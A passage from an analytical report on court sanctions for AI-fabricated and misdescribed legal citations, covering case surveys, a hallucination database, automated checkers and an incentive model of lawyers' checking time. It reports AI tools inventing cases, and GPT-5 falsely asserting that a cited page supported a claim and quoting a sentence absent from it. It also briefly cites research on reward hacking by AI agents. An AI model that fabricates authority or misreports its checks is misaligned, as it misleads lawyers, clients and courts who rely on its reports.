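| *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot* (Pennsylvania, January 2026) | Eight citations that were misquoted, off the point or from the wrong jurisdiction | Corrected nothing after the opponent spotted one | $4,000 for the lead lawyer; no fine for local counsel |
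| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (New York, February 2026) | At least 13 invented cases and eight real ones with false quotations | Made new errors in two later filings; evaded questions under oath | Client lost the case by default |

The severity of the sanctions had little to do with the number of errors. The lawyers in *Johnson* made the fewest, but Judge Manasco gave all three the same sanctions, including removal from the case, referral to the state bar, and an obligation to show the order to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in their current cases. One of them, a partner, had added ChatGPT's citations to two routine motions against firm policy, and the other two did not know. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco used the court's inherent power. Manasco acknowledged that earlier sanctions had been milder but held that nothing less would be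 enough to deter.

A judge can escalate sanctions as far as ending the case. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla entered judgment against a defendant after concluding that the defendant's lawyer would not learn. A lawyer for another defendant had found the errors in his brief in June 2025 and given him a chance to withdraw it, but he instead asked that lawyer to check a corrected draft. He then answered the order to show cause with a filing that attributed to *Mata* a sentence from an article about *Mata*. Four weeks later he submitted a brief with another false citation. Before ending a case, judges in New York generally consider bad faith, damage to the other side, any pattern, any correction, and the chance of more misconduct.

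The New York lawyer's bill of nearly $39,000 appears to come from the same case. Law360 reported in October 2026 that the judge ordered him to pay after he gave the lawyers who exposed the errors the "runaround" when they tried to collect. But the client, who had not written the briefs, bore the heaviest part of the penalty.

### Rodriguez's survey

Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, compiled tables of the errors, sanctions and sums in each of the 50 decisions, which run from *Mata* to November 2025. The tables leave out people without lawyers, unfinished cases, and cases in which the judge only gave a warning. Judges sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 in 43 of the 50 decisions and used other powers in two more. Individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. In ten decisions, judges also ordered payment of the other side's legal fees, which were usually much larger than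 the fines. Rodriguez concludes that judges have been inconsistent and that the sanctions have failed to deter.

The tables support the charge of inconsistency well. Five of the decisions each involved three invented cases. Two of those lawyers received no sanction, one paid $500, and two paid $1,000, with training and a report to the bar or disciplinary authorities in addition. Oregon's formula would have produced a $1,500 fine each time. The bad-faith standard explains part of the variation, since both lawyers who received no sanction were in New York, but the $500 fine came from Connecticut, where the same standard applies.

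The size of a fine is also a poor guide to how severe the sanction was. The lowest fine in the tables, $250, came from *Buchanan v. Vuori*, where a lawyer representing a class had filed eight invented quotations and one invented case. The judge also referred the lawyer for discipline, struck the motions to approve a settlement, and found the lawyer unfit to represent the class, according to Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026). Most lawyers would prefer a $7,500 fine to those sanctions. One of the two $7,500 figures, the highest in the tables, was only a magistrate judge's recommendation. It is probably the one that an Indiana judge later cut to $2,000, citing new guidance from the appeals court, according to Konnath's *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (2026).

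The argument that sanctions have failed to deter errors is weaker. It rests mainly on the growing number of decisions and on judges' complaints, but lawyers' use of AI was growing too. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54 percent of lawyers at private firms said they used generative AI at work. Without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs were accurate, nobody can tell whether the error rate rose or fell.

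Rodriguez proposes giving judges more discretion. Judges could award the opponent's fees even when the court itself had raised the problem, and sanctions would have to be "tailored to" deterrence instead of "limited to" it, as under the present rule. Every court would judge whether lawyers acted reasonably, regardless of bad faith. The rule-makers would also advise lawyers to confirm that the cases they cite exist and support the point, and that the argument makes sense.

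Broader discretion seems a poor way to make sanctions more consistent, and it could easily make them vary more. Fee awards are the best part of the proposal because they rise with the work the errors cause, as in *Williams*, and would pay opponents for finding misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

Another of the proposals might help deter subtle errors. Rodriguez would abolish the 21-day safe harbor for papers containing "non-existent legal authorities". According to a note beside the draft, the change also covers other false representations of law, but the proposed text does not cover them. As written, it would let an opponent seek sanctions at once for an invented case, while a lawyer who had misdescribed a real case would still have 21 days to withdraw the paper without being sanctioned.

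### Have sanctions outrun the harm?

Other commentators think judges already punish too much. In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, argue that the sanctions in *Johnson* were out of proportion. The motions were routine, the opponent lost little beyond the time spent pointing out the errors, and the firm reviewed 2,400 citations in 330 other filings without finding another invented one. Five days earlier, a bankruptcy judge had imposed a $5,500 fine and training for similar errors. They also quote Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, who sees "an overreaction by a lot of judges" and compares missing an AI error to missing a junior lawyer's mistake.

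Artigliere and Hamilton suggest that judges rate each case high, medium or low on harm, each lawyer's culpability, the response to the error, and the need for deterrence. Mostly low ratings would lead to a correction, legal fees or training, and high ones to removal from the case or a bar referral. This would make discretion a little more like a tariff, though without fixed sums. It might also help with subtle errors, because under the proposal judges would ask whether the error changed the court's decision or burdened the opponent beyond the work of correcting it. By that test, misdescribing a real case so convincingly that the judge relies on it is worse than citing an invented case for a correct point.

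Their claim that these errors usually do little harm is less convincing. The harm was often small because somebody checked. Wilner admitted that the false authorities in *Lacey* had at first persuaded or at least intrigued him, and he discovered the problem only when he tried to read them. In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by a husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases in refusing to reopen a divorce. If judges set penalties by actual harm, a careless lawyer would benefit from having a careful opponent. Even in *Johnson*, Artigliere and Hamilton write that the motions stated the law correctly, but Rodriguez's table lists unsupported propositions of law among the five.

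### Misdescribed real cases

Discretion appeals for subtle errors mainly because a judge can read the cited case, see how badly the brief distorted it, and punish accordingly. Judges do sanction lawyers who have invented no cases. Six of Rodriguez's 50 entries describe only false quotations, false facts or misstatements of law, and all six ended in sanctions. But in five of the six, the lawyers had made up some quotations or facts, which a reader can detect by searching a document. Only *Pelishek v. City of Sheboygan*, where two lawyers paid $4,500 in total, appears in the table purely for misrepresentation.

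*Parker* is the clearest example of a judge weighing the gravity of errors. Magistrate Judge S. Kate Vaughan stressed that the brief was the client's answer to a motion that could end her racial discrimination case for good. Vaughan called the brief "mission-critical" and found that the lawyer had wasted it, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Quality of Counsel's Filings Further Deteriorated* (2026). A fixed penalty per error would not have reflected those stakes. Vaughan also thought many of the errors were obvious, and a later filing still contained what looked like an error message from an AI program. The case is therefore little guide to how a judge would treat a misdescription that looked right.

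*Lifetime Well* is a better test because none of the eight defects that Kearney identified was described as a nonexistent case. The local counsel admitted that some were real cases cited for things they did not decide. Kearney treated these defects as seriously as invented cases and even called them "fake opinions". When the local counsel pointed out that the motion had partly succeeded, Kearney replied that good arguments do not excuse false support for other arguments.

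Discretion allowed Kearney to sanction the subtle errors, but the reasons for choosing $4,000 had almost nothing to do with how badly the brief had distorted each case. Kearney judged the lead lawyer's conduct instead. The sum was modest because the lawyer had to pay it personally and the financial harm was limited. A fine was necessary because she had dismissed a junior lawyer before examining her own part in the errors.

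Other judges may give subtle errors less weight. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists a case in which the court declined to sanction a self-represented person. The court's reasons included the person's lack of a lawyer and the fact that nobody alleged that any of the cited cases was completely fabricated.

A judge's freedom to choose the penalty also doesn't make errors more likely to be detected. In *Lifetime Well*, the opponent pointed out one false quotation. Kearney's staff had already found all eight problems by reading the authorities, and Kearney noted that there might be more. If they had relied on the opponent, seven would have gone unpunished. The lead lawyer's firm learned of the false quotation on the day it caught the same junior lawyer using AI in two other cases, but still filed its next brief a week later without rechecking the first.

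## Which AI errors get found

The chance that someone finds an AI error depends largely on how much work it takes to find. The three checks in the Oregon Court of Appeals' notice (existence, quotation and paraphrase) take progressively more work. A brief can pass all three and still omit a case it should have cited.

### From a quick lookup to knowing the field

Anyone can look up a citation for free on CourtListener, an archive of court decisions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. According to Hicks, the public tool takes one citation at a time, while software developers can submit a whole brief and match it against more than 18 million citations. A missing result does not prove that a case is fake. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, extracted 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed, and CourtListener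 had no record of about one in ten. Checking the missing ones may require a commercial database, and some providers charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, where one free website covers every court, a tribunal wrote that the check takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

Some false citations lead to a real case with a different name. One citation in the same study gave the volume and page of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* for a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The lookup succeeds, so the checker has to compare the names as well.

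A text search exposes a false quotation only if it is in quotation marks. In Brinsa's account, the lawyer deleted the marks instead of correcting the descriptions of the cases, so the other side had to compare those descriptions with the cases themselves.

A misdescribed case is harder to catch because the citation itself is correct. It passes a search on KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking whether a decision is still good law, and a quick skim may confirm that the case concerns a related area, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out. If the description contradicts the case outright, a reader who reaches the result will notice. But some false descriptions aren't contradicted by any passage in the decision. The benchmark in *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), for example, includes false claims that a court declined to address a common argument that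 the decision never mentions. To disprove such a claim, a reader has to go through the whole decision.

Omissions take the most work to find. If a brief leaves out a controlling case (an earlier decision the court must follow), there is no citation to look up, and a reader will notice only if they already know the case or research the question from scratch. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A commercial database can flag a decision that is no longer good law, but only a lawyer who knows the litigation will notice that an argument has been dropped. Opponents are probably the most likely to notice a missing controlling case, since it usually helps them.

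Researchers have measured how much work these checks take more carefully for AI programs than for people. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 model search tools and asked it to check short excerpts from briefs, which typically contained two citations. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and in 38.9 percent of its actions it searched or read decisions it had already retrieved. For people, the closest figures are legal bills such as the one in *Williams*, which cover much more than checking.

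### How Charlotin counts cases

Damien Charlotin started his database in April 2025, when he realised while teaching that there was little data on AI fabrications in court. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

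Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. An entry need not involve a punishment. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 158 of them, about 27 percent, recorded a payment of more than a dollar.

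Charlotin labels the errors in each entry as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, often with a number for each. He also notes whether they concern case law or something else, such as an exhibit. An entry can have several labels, because one brief can contain every kind of error. His entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, so misdescribed cases were part of the problem from the beginning. The numbers also depend on who is counting. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) put the number of nonexistent cases in the *Mata* brief at seven.

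By November 23, 2026, the database contained 2,334 cases. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. Robert's quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. A similar subtraction from the October figures in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) leaves 939. But when Bloomberg Government reported on the database at the end of December 2025, it contained only about 712 cases. Charlotin must have added roughly a quarter of the older decisions, more than 200, after that. If the database still lacks a quarter of the decisions from the third quarter of 2026, the true number is about 500, more than the first quarter's current count. Charlotin's stamina may also affect the count.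 In December 2025 he was adding five or six cases a day and said the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

### Have subtle errors replaced invented cases?

The share of each label over time would be the best evidence on this question. Anyone could calculate it from the downloadable database, but apparently no one has published it. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) covers more than 400 incidents up to mid-December 2025. Fabricated citations were the most common type, and misrepresented precedents were also frequent.

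Elrod, the chief judge of a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote in February 2026 that lawyers' AI errors now often involve real cases, with invented quotations or legal claims attached, and are harder to recognise than fake cases. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 invented quotations and five misstatements of law or fact in a brief, but no invented cases. One misstatement was that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed one. The errors in *Williams* and *Lifetime Well* followed the same pattern. Three decisions and one judge's impression make a shift towards subtler errors plausible, but do not establish it.

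Misdescribed cases can make up a larger share of the errors found even if lawyers are not misdescribing more cases. Suppose a court finds 80 invented cases and 40 misdescribed ones in one year, and 40 of each in the next. The misdescribed share rises from a third to a half only because there are fewer invented cases. If penalties had diverted effort from close reading, the number of misdescriptions per brief should have risen.

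Even a rise in that number would not show that penalties caused it, because the AI programs changed over the same period. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the free default. About 25 percent of the citations from the early versions were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent in a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures do not fit well with Charlotin's explanation, although they stop at the end of 2025 and the decline he reported came in 2026. On either account, the number of invented cases would have changed without any fines. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives checkers more to read.

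Lawyers now use research programs that search a database of real decisions before answering. These programs seldom invent a case, but they can still misdescribe one. Judges are also looking for more than invented cases. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its quotations and descriptions of court decisions, as well as its citations. Judges who start checking quotations and descriptions will find errors that would have gone unnoticed in 2023.

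### Errors that nobody catches

Charlotin can count an error only if someone noticed it and a court then wrote about it, which could greatly distort the mix of errors in the database. If lawyers filed 100 invented cases and 100 misdescribed ones, readers would find 90 of the invented cases and 10 of the misdescribed ones at the illustrative detection rates used earlier (nine in ten and one in ten). Invented cases would then appear nine times as common in the database. Even an error that judges notice can go uncounted, as the misdescribed cases in *Doiban* did.

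Charlotin told Robert there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about invented cases, which opponents and judges can find easily. His count is much weaker evidence about misdescribed cases, because a low number could mean they are rare or that few people read closely enough to find them. The error rate for either kind also cannot be calculated from his database, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

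Undetected errors also predate AI. When Liu and colleagues ran their software on federal appeals court briefs from 2012 to 2021, it found more than ten mistakes that the human authors had missed, including misspelled case names, wrong volume numbers and small misquotations. None would have changed the outcome of a case, but lawyers usually take the most care with filings to these courts.

### How often do legal AI tools make subtle errors?

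In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested AI research tools from the main legal publishers and found that they hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions, according to the UNC Law Library. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the figure includes subtle errors as well as fabrications. The publishers have changed their products since then, so the range is weak evidence about the current versions.

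Recent studies have mostly measured how well AI finds such errors, and there is no comparable figure for the tools that lawyers use now. There is evidence that the errors continue, but it doesn't show how often they occur. In Vaquill's count, 117 of the American entries involving lawyers named an AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

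Liu and colleagues also showed that a quick test can easily underestimate subtle errors. They took 300 answers in which older AI models had stated what a case decided. Earlier researchers had asked each model twice and treated an answer as reliable if the two responses agreed. By that test, 115 were reliable. Liu and colleagues then checked all 300 against Westlaw and could confirm only 42. These models are too old for the result to indicate how accurate AI is today, but the test is still flawed because a model that makes the same mistake twice will pass.

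### What automated checkers can verify

Software can now do some of the reading, and two groups of researchers have tested it with *planted errors*, which are inserted on purpose to see whether a person or program catches them. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error in excerpts from real briefs and gave several AI models tools to search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found the most, 84.4 percent overall.

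| Error | What exposes it | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, or a real citation under the wrong name | Lookup | More than 80% |
| False quotation | Text search | 95.2% |
| Right case, wrong page | Opening the page | 52.8% |
| Misdescribed case | Reading the case | 83.2% |
| Controlling case left out | Knowing the field | Not tested |

The score for wrong pages is low partly because many page numbers appear only in paid databases. The score for misdescribed cases probably makes the software look better than it is. More than half of those errors came from the older models' answers, and a slight overstatement by a lawyer would probably be harder to spot.

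Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models can tell that a citation does not support a claim. Verma took citations from court opinions and briefs, gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page or case, and asked them whether that text supported the claim. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61 percent in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs.

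In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, its explanation included a false claim that the page expressly stated something, which would reassure a lawyer who read only the explanation. One passage quoted a decision for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the page reference to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that does not appear on that page.

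A wrong page number is a mild error, because the case may well support the claim on another page. Verma's results therefore show how closely the models read, but are only indirect evidence of how well they would catch a misleading description. AI companies have released stronger models since both studies, so the best current software probably does better.

Verma also found that models that caught more errors tended to flag more sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1 percent of the sound citations in court opinions but caught just 36.5 percent of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught 60.6 percent and wrongly flagged more than a third of the sound citations. Telling the models to confirm that the page itself supported the claim helped them catch more errors but also made them more likely to flag sound citations.

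Even so, software with this many false alarms could save a court a lot of reading. On briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7 percent of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of sound citations. If a brief had 40 citations and two were wrong, a model with those rates would flag about six on average, fewer than two of them wrong. A law clerk would have about six cases to read instead of 40, with more than an 80 percent chance of finding any given error.

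If a court checked every brief this way, the probability of detecting a misdescribed case might rise from the illustrative one in ten to about eight in ten. With Oregon's $1,000 fine, the expected penalty would rise from $100 to about $800. The expected penalty for an invented case could not exceed its $500 fine, even if the court caught every one. Automated checking could therefore reverse which error carries the higher expected penalty without any change to the fines, provided that somebody read the flagged cases.

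### Who runs the checks?

There is little public evidence that courts check filings this way. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker called PelAIkan and attaches its reports to some entries in his database, but by then a court has found the problem. Judges complain that they lack time to look for errors themselves. Bloomberg Government quotes Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, who wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

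Opponents have a stronger reason to look for errors because they can receive money for finding them. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered fake citations in their filing. Opponents who fail to look can miss out on such a payment. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California Court of Appeal sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated citations but refused to make the lawyer pay the other side. Verma notes that the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order. More judges are now criticising lawyers who overlook an opponent's AI errors, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) reposted.

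A lawyer who wants to avoid that criticism can look up the citations in every incoming brief, which will catch most invented cases at very little cost. The opponents in *Williams* had to reread the cited cases, with no guarantee when they started that the court would repay them.

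## How a fixed price divides a checker's time

A lawyer who knows Oregon's fixed penalties can also guess that readers will find most invented cases and few misdescribed ones. How the lawyer divides checking time between the two depends on what an hour spent on each achieves and on whether more hours are available. Economists worked out the main results in the early 1990s, for employees whose pay depends on only part of their work.

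### Rewards for one task among several

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which gives as one example the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought the money would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills that standardised tests measure.

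In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. The worker divides effort among the tasks, and that effort has a personal cost. A reward for one task makes the worker try harder at it, but it may also pull effort out of the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom calculated how large the reward should be when the employer can measure the first of two tasks but not the second. If the worker is neutral about risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

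*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. *C*₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of that task, and *C*₁₂ is how quickly it gets harder as the worker does more of the measured one. If the tasks do not interfere, *C*₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay the full value of the measured task, *B*₁. Suppose *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 10. If the tasks compete and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half, the best reward falls from 10 to 5. If *B*₂ is 30 instead, the best reward is −5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. If the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward should be more than 10.

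Sometimes it is best to offer no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can tell whether a contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless to the homeowner without them. Without a bonus, a contractor who doesn't mind a reasonable amount of work will divide it as the homeowner prefers. With a bonus for speed, every hour of careful work reduces the bonus, so the contractor stops taking care. They gave this as a reason why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

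*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies rewards based on something other than the employer's real objective. In general, such rewards do not produce the best effort, even from a risk-neutral worker, and how well they work depends on how the measure relates to the objective. A court presumably wants briefs with few errors, especially few harmful ones, but a tariff charges only for the errors that somebody finds. The tariff would match the court's objective if the expected penalty for each kind of error were proportional to its harm. At the illustrative detection rates used earlier, Oregon's expected penalties are $450 for an invented case and $100 for a misdescribed one, but few judges would call the invented case four and a half times as harmful.

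### A checker with one hour

A small version of the model shows what such a gap can do. For each type of error, let *n* be the number of errors the checker expects in the draft, *k* the speed of checking, *d* the detection probability and *f* the fine. After *e* hours on that type, the checker has caught a share of the errors equal to

1 − exp(−*ke*),

where exp is the exponential function. Each extra minute catches the same fraction of whatever errors remain, so the first minutes achieve the most. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the exponential as one of the most frequently used detection functions in the mathematics of searching. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, call it a common choice for the chance that a worker spots an AI error. Early checks, they reason, catch the obvious errors, while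 deeper ones may require redoing a calculation or consulting an expert.

The errors that remain after *e* hours will cost the checker *n·d·f*·exp(−*ke*) in expected fines. At that point, further checking reduces the expected fines at a rate, in dollars per hour, of

*n·k·d·f*·exp(−*ke*).

A checker who wants to minimise fines starts with the type of error where checking reduces expected fines more per minute. Once the two rates are equal, the checker divides the remaining time so that they stay equal.

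In an invented example, a draft has two easy-to-detect errors and two subtle ones. The checking speed is 3 per hour for the easy errors, so 14 minutes of lookups catch half of them. It is 0.5 per hour for the subtle errors, so catching half of those takes 83 minutes of reading. Each subtle error carries an expected penalty of $100. The checker has one hour and cares only about fines.

Suppose the expected penalty for an easy error starts at $50. The first minute of lookups then saves fines at a rate of 2 × 3 × $50 = $300 an hour, compared with 2 × 0.5 × $100 = $100 an hour for the first minute of reading, so the checker starts with lookups. After 22 minutes, most of the easy errors are gone and the rate for lookups has fallen to $100 an hour, so the checker begins to read as well. By the end of the hour, the checker has spent 27 minutes on lookups and 33 on reading.

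If a tariff raises the expected penalty for an easy error to $450, lookups are initially worth $2,700 an hour. That rate would take 66 minutes to fall to $100, but the checker has only 60 minutes, so they never start reading.

| Expected penalty per easy error | Lookups | Reading | Easy errors caught | Subtle errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 27 min | 33 min | 75% | 24% | 2.03 |
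| $100 | 39 min | 21 min | 86% | 16% | 1.96 |
| $450 | 60 min | None | 95% | None | 2.10 |

The higher penalty works well on the errors it targets, but the total number of errors in the brief rises by about 3 percent. This is diversion, because the fine led the checker to stop doing the half hour of reading they used to do. The increase would hardly matter if every error did the same harm, but if a subtle error does twice the harm of an easy one, total harm rises by about 15 percent.

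Diverting some of the checker's time can be worthwhile. When the expected penalty for an easy error rises from $50 to $100, the checker moves 12 minutes from reading to lookups, and the brief improves because lookups catch more errors in that time. When expected penalties are equal, the checker has the same priorities as someone who wants as few errors as possible. Diversion becomes a problem when the penalty for easy errors goes well beyond that point. Above about $335, the checker does no reading, so raising the penalty further diverts no more time.

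The result also depends on the ratio between the two expected penalties, not their size. If a court multiplied both by ten, a checker with one hour would divide it exactly as before. Raising all fines by the same factor therefore cannot get the checker to read again, although a court could do so by raising the fine for subtle errors in proportion to how rarely readers find them.

A checker may give up reading completely, partly because even the first minute of reading saves only a modest sum under the exponential form. If the first minute achieved far more than the rest, a sensible checker would always read a little. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) found the same pattern by applying Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI agents with a fixed amount of effort. These agents put too little effort into qualities that their evaluators do not measure,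 and may abandon some of them if the first bit of effort has only a limited benefit.

A checker can face the same incentive without a published price. A judge with full discretion might impose the same sanction on a brief whenever an error of any kind comes to light. If readers find nine in ten of the remaining invented cases and one in ten of the misdescribed ones, a checker with one hour would again spend all of it on lookups, however large the sanction, because of the gap in detection. The judge could offset that gap by punishing misdescribed cases much more severely.

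### When the checker can buy more time

The one-hour limit matters as much as the fines. If the checker could instead buy as much time as needed at $300 an hour, for example by paying a colleague, any check that saves more than $300 in fines per hour would be worth doing, whatever else the checker does.

At an expected penalty of $50, lookups save exactly $300 an hour at first and less after that, so they are not worth starting. At $450, the checker spends 44 minutes on lookups and catches 89 percent of the easy errors. Reading saves at most $100 an hour, so the checker does none at either penalty. The tariff cuts the errors left in the brief from 4 to about 2.2, but does not reduce the subtle ones. The checker neglects those errors, but the tariff does not divert time from reading to lookups, because the checker was not reading to begin with.

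Even if reading were worthwhile for the checker, a higher penalty for easy errors would not divert time from it. If readers found half of the misdescribed cases, a $1,000 fine would make the expected penalty $500. The checker would then spend 61 minutes reading and catch 40 percent of the subtle errors, whether the penalty for an easy error was $50 or $450. The two decisions are separate because an extra hour of lookups does not make an hour of reading more expensive. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can set the reward for each task without considering the others when the tasks are independent in cost and in how the employer measures them.

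The checker therefore diverts attention from one task to another only if time is limited or each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In the version of the model Holmstrom and Milgrom used most, the cost of effort depends on total attention and rises at an increasing rate, so more attention to one task raises the cost of adding attention to the others.

If an hour of the checker's time costs more the longer they work, a higher penalty for easy errors can draw time away from reading even as total checking time rises. Suppose the cost of time rises steadily, from $50 an hour after half an hour of work to $100 an hour after one hour and $200 an hour after two. With the original expected penalty of $100 per subtle error and $50 per easy one, the checker spends about 26 minutes on lookups and 23 on reading. With $450 per easy error, the checker spends about 64 minutes on lookups and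 stops reading. Total checking time rises by about 15 minutes, and the number of errors left falls slightly, from 2.19 to 2.08. A court that looked only at total checking time or total errors would conclude that the tariff had worked and miss that the checker had stopped reading the cases.

Which version fits a lawyer depends mostly on the office. A large firm can give the reading to another associate at about the same hourly cost, so a tariff there is more likely to leave neglect in place than to cause diversion. A lawyer working alone the night before a deadline is much more like the checker with one hour, as is someone with a day job and no lawyer.

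A time limit may also change whether people check. Huang and colleagues modelled a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. When they capped the worker's time, some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer had time to. Those who were poor at spotting AI errors gave it to AI without checking, because checking would have taken time and caught few errors, so a tight deadline led them to neglect checking even without a fine.

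Giving a checker more time can undo the diversion even if the fines stay the same. In the original example, a checker with two free hours instead of one would read for 46 minutes, even with a fine of $450 per easy error, and would catch about a third of the subtle errors. The extra reading time in the *Doiban* lawyer's new office procedures may therefore help with misdescribed cases.

### Where the prediction fails

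The exponential form assumes that lookups always leave some easy errors to catch, but a list of citations is finite. Suppose that looking up every citation takes half an hour and exposes both invented cases. Lookups then save fines at a steady $200 an hour if the expected penalty is $50 per case, and $1,800 an hour if it is $450. Both rates beat the $100 an hour from reading, so a checker with one hour finishes the list first at either penalty and reads for the remaining half hour. The tariff therefore takes no time away from reading.

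This is a serious objection to the simplest form of the model, because a checker can expose invented cases with a finite list of lookups. Real checking probably falls somewhere in between, because tracking down real citations that the free archive lacks can take much of the evening, and confirming quotations takes even longer.

Diversion also disappears if one reading catches both types of error. Someone who opens and reads every cited case will also discover that some of them do not exist. Suppose the checker who buys time at $300 an hour can check only by reading in full, which catches easy errors at a speed of 3 and subtle ones at a speed of 0.5. At a fine of $50 per easy error, the checker reads for about 8 minutes and catches 6 percent of the subtle errors. At $450, the checker reads for 49 minutes and catches 34 percent. Raising the fine for invented cases therefore also leads the checker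 to find many more misdescribed ones. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this is the case in which *C*₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly.

A lawyer can usually check that a case exists without reading it. Searching for a case name is much faster than reading the case, and a lawyer who worries only about invented cases has no reason to read the ones that exist. Such a lawyer will do both checks only if something other than the fine requires the reading, as the certificate in *Ringo* did.

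Professional pride can protect reading too. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay, and that most people enjoy work up to a point. Many lawyers would be ashamed to misdescribe a case even if nobody noticed. Suppose the checker with one hour would pay $500, on top of the expected fine, to avoid leaving any error of either kind in the brief. Raising the expected penalty for an easy error from $50 to $450 then cuts reading from 22 minutes to 13. Without that pride, it would cut reading from 33 minutes to none. Pride of this strength therefore reduces diversion but doesn't prevent it. A lawyer who treats reading every case as a fixed rule, and stays late if necessary, would not divert any time from reading.

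The fine could also weaken the pride, as the Haifa fine may have weakened the parents' sense of obligation. The model would not capture this effect because it takes the $500 as given.

Pride also affects whether Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to the homeowner applies to courts. A court following it would stop punishing lawyers for citing invented cases and trust them to divide their time well. That would make sense only if lawyers already checked their citations willingly, and the number of filings with invented cases suggests that many do not.

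A law firm can also give the two checks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered an employer who divides many small tasks between two equally able workers, one of whom will work longer than the other. The employer does best by giving all the hardest-to-measure tasks to one worker and all the easiest to the other. The employer can then reward the easy-to-measure tasks strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. They warned that some tasks cannot be separated, such as a factory worker's speed and care, but looking up citations and reading cases can be. If a clerk does the lookups and a lawyer does the reading, a tariff on invented cases mainly pushes the clerk to spend more time on lookups. It does not give the lawyer a stronger reason to read, so the lawyer may still neglect the reading.

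Finally, the model assumes the draft is fixed. A lawyer facing a tariff might cite fewer cases or stop using AI to draft, and either change would reduce *n* and leave more time per citation. As AI programs make fewer errors, *n* will fall anyway, and so will the value of an hour of checking.

### Evidence from factories and tennis

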